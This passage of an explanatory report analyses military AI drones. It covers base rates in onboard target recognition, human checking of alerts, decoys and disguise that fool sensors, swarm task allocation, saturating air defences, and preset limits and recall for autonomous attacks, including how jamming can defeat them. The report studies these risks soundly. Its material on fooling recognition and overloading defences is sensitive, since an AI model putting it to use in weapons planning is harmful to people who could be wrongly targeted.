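Share of alarms that are correct: 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 199) = about 19 per cent

The software classifies about 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet roughly four out of five of its 247 alarms are false. Ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the launchers do. Statisticians call the share of launchers among all the vehicles the base rate. A test's accuracy figure is little help in judging how far to trust an alarm unless the base rate in the search area is also known.

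The software is still very useful. At 30 seconds per picture, a person would need 83 hours to look at all 10,000 vehicles but only about two hours to check the 247 alarms.

The checking has to be accurate, though. If the person correctly approves 95 per cent of the launchers and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms, about 20 of the 65 approved vehicles will not be launchers. To reduce the share of mistakes among approved vehicles to 5 per cent, the checker would have to reject almost 99 per cent of the false alarms. Somebody who only glances at a picture to confirm the software's label is unlikely to manage that. The checker needs to judge the vehicle independently, have time to do so and be able to ask for another look.

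Decoys make it much harder to check the software's detections. If the enemy adds 100 dummy launchers and the software flags 95 of them, a checker who approves half of those will mistake about 48 dummies for real launchers.

| | Software's alarms | Share that are launchers | Vehicles the checker approves | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 247 | 19% | 65 | 69% |
| 100 decoys | 342 | 14% | 113 | 40% |

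The decoys only slightly reduce the quality of the alarms, because most of the alarms were already false. They reduce the quality of the alarms that pass the human check far more, because a person can easily reject a bread van but may not be able to reject a good copy of a launcher.

A second look helps most if its errors differ from those of the first. If a different sensor had the same error rates but its errors were independent, requiring both to agree would leave about 45 launchers and four false alarms. Real sensors do worse because the same object, such as a lorry carrying a long pipe, might fool both. However, an inflatable dummy may look right in a photograph, while a thermal image could show that it has no warm engine.

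Planners can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller area. If intelligence reports point to a district with 500 vehicles and 40 of the launchers, the same software would produce about 47 alarms, and four in five would be correct. But the drone would miss the ten launchers outside the district.

Disguise causes the opposite problem, because it makes the software ignore a target. The maker of a small flapping-wing drone says that other companies' sensors classified it as a bird at a US Air Force event in September 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Ornadyne bird-like O1 drone fools sensors at Edwards* notes that no government evaluator has confirmed this. The claim is still plausible, because air-defence software filters out birds to avoid false alarms.

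### Target recognition in Ukraine and in tests

The best wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that software aboard drones could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions, up from 300 metres. These drones are mostly small and cheap. A Reaper-sized aircraft has better cameras but would be much further from its targets.

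The researchers also found that the software could detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people. This advantage does not last unless engineers keep retraining the software on new pictures, because the other side changes its disguises. For this reason, a Ukrainian defence ministry team keeps a separate set of test pictures, including tanks under nets and in bushes, to measure false alarms. The team found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model.

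The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was more sceptical in June 2025, finding that drones with machine vision could lock onto a target and follow it after losing their link, but needed a person to tell targets apart. The two accounts partly describe different products, since following a target a person has chosen is much easier than finding one. CSIS also relied on manufacturers, who have a reason to describe their best results. Both accounts are more than a year old, and small onboard computers and the models they run have improved since.

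Error rates need careful definitions. Zvook, a network of ground microphones in Ukraine that listens for drones and missiles, has a false positive rate of 1.6 per cent, according to CSIS. This could mean that 1.6 per cent of its alarms are wrong, which would make the system excellent, or that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, in which case false alarms from thousands of passing cars would swamp the real warnings. The first meaning fits better with how Ukraine uses the network, because many radar crews keep their radars off until Zvook raises an alarm.

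American tests have covered parts of the same process. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes an Army exercise in which a small drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back its detections without further human action. The Army calls its software "aided" target recognition because soldiers choose which detections to put forward for attack. The Army has since tried the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona with groups of drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*.

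DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in another set of flights, AI aboard the X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16, used live infrared data to follow a real T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The testers had arranged for the T-38 to be there, so the flights did not test whether the AI could decide if an unknown aircraft was hostile.

In a Swedish demonstration in early 2026, a drone detected several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and attacked it, all without using its data link, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The search took about 200 seconds. A short search on a test range involves few ordinary vehicles that could confuse the software, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how often the drone would raise false alarms over a busy road.

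None of these accounts gives the share of real targets that a drone finds when searching a realistic area, or the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. As in the launcher example, outsiders need both numbers to estimate how many alarms would be correct.

### Deciding what to send

A drone with a good link can send everything and let people sort it out, but as the link gets worse, the software has to leave more out. Suppose each picture of a suspected launcher takes up 4 million bits, and a short text report with a label, a time and a location takes up 1,600. On a link that carries 5 million bits a second, the pictures for all 247 alarms take just over three minutes to send. If jamming cuts the link to 10,000 bits a second, the pictures take more than 27 hours, about as long as a Reaper can fly, while the text reports take about 40 seconds.

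Onboard classification matters more as bandwidth shrinks. A person who receives the drone's pictures can catch the software's mistakes, but over a poor link that person may receive only a label and a location, and cannot check whether the label is right.

A reasonable compromise is to send small cropped pictures of the most likely targets. At 160,000 bits each, ten of them would take less than three minutes on the slow link. The person could check those ten, but the software would have chosen them from 247. If its ranking were no better than chance, only about two would show launchers.

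Planners can also set in advance what the drone reports. General Atomics describes drones that pass many targets on a patrol but transmit only when they detect particular military units under preset conditions, and then only in a short burst. This saves communications capacity and makes the drone harder to locate. It also means people may never learn about something important that planners did not anticipate.

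In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, the software company Scaleout Systems cut the connection to a test computer in Uppsala. The computer kept detecting objects at full speed and stored the results. When the connection returned, it first sent a signal that it was working, then urgent alerts and finally technical data. Both computers were on the ground, so the demonstration tested how the software handles a lost link but not how it performs on a moving aircraft.

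Aircraft can also pass messages to each other. In General Atomics' example, drones at the front of a long formation lose their satellite links to jamming, and an aircraft further back relays their reports. Quantum Systems' Vector, a small surveillance drone that Ukraine has used in large numbers, switches frequencies when an enemy jams the one it is using. It also navigates by camera when GPS fails, because a drone without its own position cannot give an accurate location for anything it detects.

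### From a sighting to a strike

In Anderson's scenario, an unarmed reconnaissance drone alerts a fighter pilot, who then gives a nearby combat drone a new task. The pilot could also order the combat drone to suppress the air defences around the target. A person remains in charge of the attack, but the reconnaissance drone's selection of targets limits the pilot's options most. If it has searched 10,000 vehicles and reported one, the pilot decides whether to attack that vehicle without considering the other 9,999.

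An alert should show how often similar alarms have been correct in that kind of area, and include a picture if the link allows it. A pilot who reads "missile launcher, 95 per cent" might reasonably think there is a 95 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. If the figure is instead the share of launchers that the software finds, the chance in the invented example is 19 per cent.

A location also goes out of date quickly. A vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within five kilometres after five minutes, an area of almost 80 square kilometres. The report needs a time as well as a position, and somebody has to keep watching the vehicle or find it again. If the combat drone searches for it and picks out a similar vehicle nearby, the pilot's approval does not cover that second vehicle.

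The combat drone's own sensors could provide a second check. But if both aircraft run the same recognition software, the combat drone will probably repeat the other aircraft's mistake, and the pilot may take their agreement as confirmation. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they used different software or different types of sensor.

Ukraine already uses Vector surveillance drones to find targets and send precise locations to heavier strike drones such as the Nemesis. Vectors also help artillery crews correct their aim. When CSIS described the Vector's target recognition software, Quantum Systems was still developing it and said that people would keep making the final decisions.

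US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover unarmed aircraft, so much of the protection against a bad alert depends on how commanders set up the search and the checks on alerts. Anderson points out that military rules already include limits that software can measure, such as protected zones, lists of sensitive sites and minimum safe distances. A surveillance drone could check each location against these limits before sending it, and attach a warning if a hospital is nearby. It would miss a clinic that opened in a school last week if nobody had added it to the list.

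## Attack swarms

The aircraft in an attack swarm share information, so some can search while others jam radars or strike, and the rest can take over when one is lost. Swarms have flown in American trials since 2016, and small groups of drones have coordinated in limited ways in Ukraine. There is no good public evidence of a large swarm doing all of this against an enemy trying to stop it.

### Swarms, mass raids and light shows

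Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed one-way attack drones. An attack of any size is a mass raid if each drone flies to a target that planners chose before launch and takes no account of the others. In a mass raid, nothing replaces a drone that a defender shoots down unless planners sent a spare, whereas in a swarm another aircraft can take over its task.

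Drones in a light show look more coordinated than drones in a raid, but they adapt just as little. They follow preprogrammed routes under central control, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge*, so the display would fail if drones were jammed or lost.

The technology can still be useful to a military. Swarm Defense (2026), which grew out of a light-show business and now makes one-way attack drones, says its software lets one operator control thousands of drones and reroutes them in flight to prevent collisions. A swarm also needs a way to decide which aircraft should do what.

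Some weapons coordinate in simple ways. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile can be fired in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a similar method in Russia's V2U attack drone. Each V2U has wings of a different colour, which shows its place in the queue. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks that target instead. Because the drones coordinate by sight, there is no radio signal to jam, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn and lead those behind it to do the same.

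### Sharing a picture and dividing the work

The members of a more capable swarm regularly send each other their positions, remaining fuel and detections. Software combines these reports into one picture. This is difficult because two aircraft looking at the same lorry from different sides will report slightly different positions, and the software has to work out whether there are two lorries or one. If it gets this wrong, two aircraft may target the same vehicle, or the swarm may ignore a real second vehicle.

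The software then assigns tasks and keeps revising them. When an aircraft has been silent for a set time, the others treat it as lost and make its task available again. A short wait can duplicate work, because the silent aircraft may only have flown behind a hill, but a long wait leaves part of the job undone.

Engineers can put the job of assigning tasks in different places.

| Method | What assigns the tasks | Main strength | Main weakness |
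|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One computer, on the ground or in a larger aircraft | It has all the reports, so it can look for the best overall plan | If jamming cuts it off, nobody gets new tasks |
| Leader-based | One aircraft in the group | The links are short and the plan stays consistent | The group needs a successor if it loses the leader |
| Distributed | All the aircraft, by exchanging messages | No single loss stops the group | Aircraft with different information may reach different answers |

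The distributed method also needs more communication. A central computer directing 100 aircraft needs 100 links. If every aircraft exchanges data with every other, there are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. Broadcasting helps, because one message can reach every aircraft in range, but the aircraft still share limited radio capacity. They can save capacity by communicating only with their neighbours, although information then takes longer to spread through the swarm.

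Designers often combine the methods. *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (2024) compares several arrangements, including one with ten worker robots and two guides. All twelve explored. When a guide found the target, the workers returned home and waited for the guides to lead them to it. The robots bid for their places in the chain.

### An auction for search areas

Bidding also works for dividing up a search. If three aircraft have to search three areas, each one estimates how many minutes it would take to reach and search each area, and broadcasts the estimates as bids.

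| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| Aircraft B | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Aircraft C | 22 | 13 | 20 |

In each round, the aircraft with the lowest bid wins that area and drops out, and the rounds continue until every area has an aircraft. A wins the north with a bid of 10 minutes. B then wins the centre with 12 minutes, the lowest remaining bid. C is left with the south, which takes 20 minutes, bringing the total for the three aircraft to 42 minutes.

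The result would be slightly better if B took the south and C took the centre. The total would then be 41 minutes, and the whole search would finish after 18 minutes instead of 20. The auction missed this plan because it assigned the centre before the south. A central computer could compare all six possible plans in this example, but ten aircraft and ten areas would give more than 3.6 million, and an auction can find a good plan with much less work than comparing them all.

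If B crashes just after the auction, the centre is unassigned again, and A and C both bid to search it after their own areas. A would need another 14 minutes and C another 13. If the lowest extra time wins, C gets the centre and finishes 33 minutes after the start. If the earliest finish wins, A gets it and finishes after 24 minutes. The engineers have to choose what a bid measures, and in this case that choice matters more than the small flaw in the original auction.

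Without a central auctioneer, each aircraft applies the same rule to the bids it has received. If the message carrying B's bid for the centre is lost before it reaches C, both may go there and leave the south unsearched.

Two companies tested this kind of adjustment near Delhi in 2026. Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act* reports that a group of drones divided a search area, and when one returned with a low battery, the others took over its share. The drones had no central control station, so they did coordinate with each other. But the area was only 20,000 square metres, about three football pitches, and the account comes from the companies.

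### Overloading a defence

Militaries want large numbers of attackers partly because a defence can stop only so many at once. If a defence can stop 27 attackers before the rest arrive, 13 get through in an attack of 40 and 53 get through in an attack of 80. In this example, doubling the attack roughly quadruples the number that get through, because the first 40 already fully occupy the defence.

This calculation assumes that the defence has a fixed capacity, wastes no shots and cannot reload in time, and that all attackers are equally dangerous. If the defence could instead stop the same share of any attack, it would stop 54 of 80 attackers and 26 would get through. Twenty-six would also get through if the 80 came in two waves of 40 and the defence had time to reload between them.

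Defenders can add other weapons. The table shows how three additions would change the result, again with invented numbers.

| Defence | Get through out of 40 | Get through out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 27 | 13 | 53 |
| Also has 30 cheap interceptors, each with a 60% chance of stopping an attacker | 2 | 35 |
| Also jams, turning back a quarter of the attackers first | 3 | 33 |
| Also has an area weapon, which disables ten attackers first | 3 | 43 |

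The defence has 30 interceptors. Against 40 attackers, it can send two at each of the 13 it would otherwise miss. Against 80, it would otherwise miss 53, and the interceptors stop only 18 of them. Jamming affects a share of the attack, so it turns back more aircraft when more arrive, but it does little against aircraft that need neither satellite navigation nor a data link. An area weapon, such as a powerful microwave beam, can disable several aircraft at once, but fewer if they are far apart.

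Defenders have begun testing their own drone groups. US Africa Command flew nine interceptor drones in a three-by-three "zone defense", according to Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones*. In September 2026 Lockheed Martin demonstrated defensive drones that formed a barrier and moved it as an opposing swarm changed course. Lockheed said the barrier held when some drones temporarily lost their connections, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. These drones coordinated with one another, but nine interceptors could stop at most nine attackers, so the approach would need far more aircraft against the larger attack in the example.

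Attackers can overload a defence without coordinating in flight, as in a mass raid or a salvo of cruise missiles. Coordination matters more once they get through. If 13 attackers get through and each picks one of 13 targets at random, they will reach only about eight different targets on average, because some will pick the same one. If they divide the targets among themselves, they can reach all 13.

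### Perdix and OFFSET

The first American swarm to attract wide attention used a small drone called Perdix, which engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology originally designed. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense said the drones made decisions collectively, flew in formation and adjusted when others joined or left. William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, said that the drones were not preprogrammed and that the swarm had no leader.

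By this account, Perdix was a distributed swarm. The test also showed that the drones could survive ejection from a fighter at Mach 0.6. But the Department gave no measurements of how well the drones divided their tasks, and it mentioned no enemy or jamming. The test is better evidence that 103 small aircraft can fly as a group than that they could carry out an attack.

DARPA then tested swarms in mock towns under its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) explains that the aim was to support ground forces in cities with teams of air and ground vehicles. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman led the two main teams. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator directed 130 real and 30 simulated drones for Raytheon and another directed 174 vehicles for Northrop, according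 to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*.

The Raytheon team's swarm relied on central coordination. Its commander wore a virtual reality headset and chose a tactic, such as inspecting a building. A program called the dispatcher could then pick nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and each vehicle planned its own route. In engineers.scot's *swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Julie Adams, a robotics researcher on the team, compared this to a quarterback choosing a play.

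Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They measured the workload of two commanders during twelve shifts of the final exercise. Software estimated workload every five seconds from signs such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Scores of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, were in overload. The average score was about 47, and the highest was just over 70.

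Some periods were more difficult than that average suggests. On the day senior visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came on another day, when the radio network kept failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. Faults in the system were evidently harder to handle than a large number of working vehicles. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic assignment and had to choose vehicles one by one.

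The study is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large group through general orders, but it had only two participants, and both had helped to develop the system. Their headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used average values from a model for visual workload, which is probably a large part of this job. The shift with the most vehicles had two commanders, who split the town.

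"One person" also excludes the team members who kept the swarm running by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and looking after the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitors the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff.

The targets were also easy to recognise. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and a vehicle identified each one by reading its tag and looking up what it represented. The exercises therefore tested how to assign and move a swarm much more than how to identify objects.

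In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones and asked them which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy changed little when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, but it fell after the swarm grew by eight or more. After small reductions, people felt almost as busy as before. Real software would probably report a missing drone automatically, so the experiment is better evidence about people's attention than about how large a swarm they could command. It does suggest that a commander may struggle when a second group suddenly joins the first.

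### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Most recent American work concerns the software that links commanders to drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would turn a spoken, typed or touch-based order into tasks for a mixed fleet. The Pentagon announced in November that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the entries went through live tests and that the Pentagon plans to publish results once the competition ends.

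Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many vehicles took part or whether they coordinated after receiving their tasks. It is also unclear whether voice control helps. Speaking is faster than working through menus, but if a commander says "search near the bridge" and the map shows two bridges, the software has to prompt the commander to choose or select one itself.

More detail is available on a 2026 US Navy exercise at Key West, but only from a supplier. Swarm Aero (2026) says one operator used its software to direct air and sea drones through a complete attack, from finding targets to checking the damage, and that all three live shots hit. The software coordinated seven types of vehicle, but the company does not explain whether the vehicles adjusted to each other's losses. Three shots are too few to establish a success rate, because a system that hit half the time would hit three out of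 three in one exercise out of eight.

Other American events provide less evidence. In the Navy's December 2025 test, a virtual fighter directed two drones, which was closer to an escort mission than a swarm. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists the companies invited to demonstrate or observe autonomous systems in Florida in June, but it was written before the event.

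British trials have used small groups of coordinated drones for reconnaissance rather than attack. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) says the British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with eight drones that a person commands as a group. In June 2026, British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain, and software coordinated their search of assigned areas.

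In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced a flight of 119 small fixed-wing drones, slightly more than the Perdix test, but outsiders could not check from the announcement how much of the flight was preprogrammed. *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild* (2022) describes the best-documented Chinese demonstration, in which Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Each drone planned its own path and shared it with the others, so the coordination was distributed. However, the drones only had to avoid the trees and each other, which is much simpler than dividing up an attack among themselves.

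### Coordinated drones in Ukraine

Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Several Ukrainian companies therefore sell software that lets one operator control a group of drones.

Sine Engineering's Pasika system flies drones to an area, where they circle and communicate by radio until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A system from another company, Swarmer, has used one scout, with which the operator finds a target, and two bombers, which then attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25. In both systems, software coordinates the flying, but a person chooses the targets.

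Ukraine's defence ministry is expanding a similar technology, which frontline units already use to deliver cargo. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software works out routes that keep the drones from colliding. According to the ministry's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. The software plans the routes centrally, and there is no sign that the drones divide tasks among themselves.

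People disagree about whether any of this amounts to a swarm. Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, but Alex Fink is Swarmer's US chief executive and so has a commercial interest in that description. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in the spring that swarms were still "in the testing phase", according to The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. The same article quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a rival autonomy company, calling swarms "totally overhyped".

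The accounts are consistent if they describe different things. Fink says Swarmer's early technology has been used in combat since April 2024, and that in one use the software only brings several drones to an area before human pilots take over. That is useful and clearly involves coordination, but it is much simpler than hundreds of drones dividing an attack among themselves. Teams of a few drones have probably fought as simple swarms, while larger teams are still in testing.

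Russia claims to have gone further. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* cites an article in the Russian defence ministry's journal about groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones, Russia's version of the Shahed. According to the journal article, AI divided the drones into scouts, decoys and attackers, and they overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300 to 400 per cent in February 2026. These claims come from one side in the war, and the percentage means little without knowing how many drones the defences could stop. Even if the drones did overload the defences, that would not prove they coordinated, since a mass raid can overload defences without coordination.

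The Straits Times credits Israel with the first use of a combat swarm, in Gaza in 2021, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated.

### Limits in place of approvals

A person can approve each target for a scout and two bombers. But if 40 aircraft each found a possible target in the same minute, one person taking 20 seconds per decision would need more than 13 minutes to answer them all. An aircraft flying at 100 knots would cover about 22 nautical miles while waiting for the last answer, and its target might have moved. Fourteen people could answer the requests in a minute, but that would lose much of the saving in staff, and jamming could still block the requests.

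The alternative is to decide in advance what the swarm may do. According to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), the general who oversaw the orchestrator competition wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. For an attack, the constraints could cover the area, time, type of target and number of attacks, and the commander could keep the power to recall the swarm. The constraints and the recall each depend on a different part of the system, so they can fail in different ways.

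| Limit | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A five-kilometre square with no villages | False navigation signals put the aircraft in the wrong place |
| Time | No attacks after 20 minutes | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
| Target type | Mobile radars only | The software mistakes another vehicle for a radar |
| Number | Six attacks at most | Separated groups lose count |
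| Recall | The commander can cancel the mission | Jamming blocks the message |

The time limit is the most dependable, because an aircraft needs only its own clock to obey it. Recall is the most flexible but the easiest to block. A swarm that keeps attacking until it receives a recall message is therefore much riskier than one that stops unless it receives permission to continue, although jamming would halt the second swarm.

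Jamming could cause a distributed swarm to exceed its limit on attacks. If a swarm limited to six attacks is split into three groups and each keeps its own count, it could make 18. Planners could prevent this by giving each group two attacks before launch, but a group that found no targets could not pass its share to the others.

Limiting the number of attacks also does not improve the choice of targets. In the earlier example of a drone searching for missile launchers, 19 per cent of the software's alarms were correct. A swarm with the same software and permission for six attacks would hit about one launcher and five ordinary vehicles. In the smaller district that intelligence had pointed to, four in five alarms were correct, so about five of the six attacks would hit launchers. Choosing the search area well can therefore prevent more mistakes than limiting the number of attacks.

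A commander who sets these limits approves every attack that could fall within them, mostly against objects nobody has seen yet, whereas a commander who approves a single attack has at least seen a picture of the target. Any legal review of the weapon therefore has to examine how its software selects targets. Fink does not think the technology is ready for that step, and said that Swarmer wants people to decide what counts as a valid target.

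### When every aircraft makes the same mistake

Suppose each of 100 aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = about 63 per cent

Even a swarm of reliable aircraft is therefore likely to make a mistake if it is large enough, but it would usually make few. The average is one mistake, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3 per cent.

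Aircraft that run the same software do not fail independently. In the extreme case, a single fault appears in 1 per cent of missions and affects all 100 aircraft in the swarm. The average is still one error per mission, the same as if each aircraft had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, but the chance of any error falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. When the fault appears, however, it causes 100 errors. Someone who knew only the average, or only how often missions went wrong, could easily prefer the more dangerous swarm.

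Most real swarms would fall between these extremes. If n is the number of aircraft, p the chance that each one errs and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical spread around the average is:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 100 aircraft and a 1 per cent error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 1.0 if the errors are independent and 9.9 if they always happen together. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it from 1.0 to 3.3, so even a little shared software or equipment can make bad missions much worse.

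In OFFSET, some failures affected many vehicles at once. The Raytheon team's vehicles all used one radio network, and each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher. On 17 November 2021 this held up most of the swarm for an hour and a half. When the aircraft took off in high winds, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky. Adams and colleagues suspect that gusts tilted them beyond a limit in their settings. Other models kept flying, which shows the benefit of a mixed fleet.

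Errors can also spread through the shared picture. If one aircraft mislabels a bus as a radar vehicle and broadcasts the label, the others may assign an attack on it without confirming it with their own sensors. A second aircraft that runs the same recognition software would be a poor check, as with a scout and a combat drone.

Shared faults are difficult to find by testing. A hundred successful flights in clear weather may provide almost no evidence of how the same software will behave in fog. Engineers can vary the test conditions, and an air force can send an update to a few aircraft before the rest. It could also run different software on different parts of the swarm, although this costs more and makes the group's behaviour harder to predict. The limit on the number of attacks is the simplest protection, because a swarm permitted six attacks can make at most six wrong ones, provided the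 fault does not also affect the count.

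## Resupply and refuelling drones

A resupply drone carries no weapon, so its worst failures are crashes, collisions and failed deliveries. Militaries want drones to carry cargo between bases, deliver supplies to troops near the front and refuel other aircraft in flight. Anderson groups these jobs under "mobility", though they involve very different aircraft, from helicopters that lower rations into outposts to jet tankers.

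### Why scattered bases need more deliveries

Small, scattered airfields are harder to destroy than one large base, which is why American crews have practised relaunching Furies from dispersed sites. However, each airfield needs its own fuel, missiles and spare parts. One spare radar part may be enough for 24 fighters at a single base, but if they are spread over six airfields, the air force needs six spares or a quick way to move one. Sending a 50-pound part on a large crewed transport wastes most of the aircraft's capacity and puts a crew at risk.

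Distance adds to the problem in the Pacific. Guam is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan, a ten-hour flight for a propeller aircraft at 150 knots. A cargo drone could unload, refuel and set off again without waiting for a crew to rest.

Fighters need tankers to cover long distances, and crewed tankers are in short supply. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) reports that the US Air Force's main tanker fleet has fallen short of its availability goals. Hoehn and colleagues argue that uncrewed tankers could reduce the threat to crewed ones, especially far from airbases. Longer-range aircraft would rely less on tankers. TWZ's *Navy Wants 1000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets* reports that the US Navy wants future carrier drones to be able to attack targets at least 1,000 nautical miles from the ship without refuelling, though tankers could extend that range.

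### A cargo flight, step by step

Resupply starts with loading the aircraft, which is stable only if its centre of gravity stays within limits. Loaders find the centre of gravity by multiplying each weight by its distance from the nose, adding the results and dividing by the total weight.

Suppose an aircraft weighs 5,000 pounds without cargo, balances 10 feet behind the nose and can fly safely with its centre of gravity anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5 feet. It takes on two 1,000-pound crates, one at 8 feet and one at 14:

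(5,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 8 + 1,000 × 14) ÷ 7,000 = 10.3 feet

The aircraft can take off safely, but if the first outpost takes the front crate, the centre of gravity moves back to 10.7 feet, which is outside the limit. Unloading the rear crate first would leave it at 9.7 feet. Software can easily calculate this, but somebody has to enter the right weights and unload the right crate. A pilot might notice if the ground crew took the wrong one.

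Next, planners choose a route that allows for wind, high ground and enemy weapons, and leaves enough fuel to reach another landing site. They also need clearance to use the airspace, so that air traffic controllers know where the drone will be, friendly artillery crews don't fire through its path, and air-defence crews don't fire at it. Controllers need to know beforehand what the drone will do if its data link fails.

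Clearance does not keep every other aircraft out of the way. If a cargo drone at 120 knots flies head-on towards a light aircraft at 100 knots, they close at 220 knots. A sensor that detects the other aircraft two nautical miles away gives the drone about 33 seconds to recognise the danger and turn. A pilot on board would have the same time but could also look out of the window. The drone depends on its sensors, especially if the other aircraft isn't broadcasting its position.

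At the destination, the drone can land, lower its cargo on a line or drop it by parachute. A parachute drop avoids the landing but is less accurate. If a crate takes 25 seconds to come down and the wind is three metres a second stronger than forecast, it lands 75 metres from the intended spot. The drone then needs another check of its balance and fuel before it flies home, perhaps carrying broken equipment.

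### Why the landing is hardest

Choosing a safe place to land is usually the hardest part of a flight without a pilot. On a runway, surveyors have already measured the length and slope and mapped the obstacles, and staff keep people and vehicles away. In a field, the software has to assess the ground and check for obstacles, people and vehicles itself.

| Landing site | What planners know beforehand | What the software still has to work out |
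|---|---|---|
| Runway | Position, length, surface and nearby obstacles | Wind, and whether anything is blocking it |
| Ship at sea | The deck's size and shape | Where the ship is and how the deck is moving |
| Unprepared field | Rough position, perhaps an old photograph | Slope, soft ground, wires, loose objects, people and wind |

Wires can be difficult for a drone to detect. For a camera with an image 4,000 pixels across and a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about five centimetres at a distance of 200 metres, so a wire one centimetre thick fills only a fifth of a pixel. A laser scanner can do better, but its pulses may pass on either side of the wire. The software therefore can't treat a failure to detect a wire as strong evidence that none is there. Helicopters also blow up dust in the last few metres of a landing, which can blind the sensors when the drone needs them most.

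The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot* reports that in a test the US Navy announced in October 2026, a drone used its camera to recognise the ship and software to predict how the deck would rise and fall. Landing drones at sea normally requires expensive radar and recovery equipment on the ship. The Navy plans to adapt the software for larger aircraft, including resupply drones. It did not name the drone or ship used in the test, or describe the sea conditions. The method depends on knowing what the ship looks like, so it would need considerable changes to land a drone in an unfamiliar field.

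### K-MAX in Afghanistan

The best wartime evidence on resupply drones still comes from Afghanistan, where roadside bombs made supply convoys dangerous. The US Marine Corps sent two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters there in 2011. According to Helicopters Magazine, some in the military doubted that drones were suitable for cargo, partly because K-MAX could carry less than a supply vehicle. But it could fly for up to 12 hours at a time, at night and in some weather that grounded crewed aircraft.

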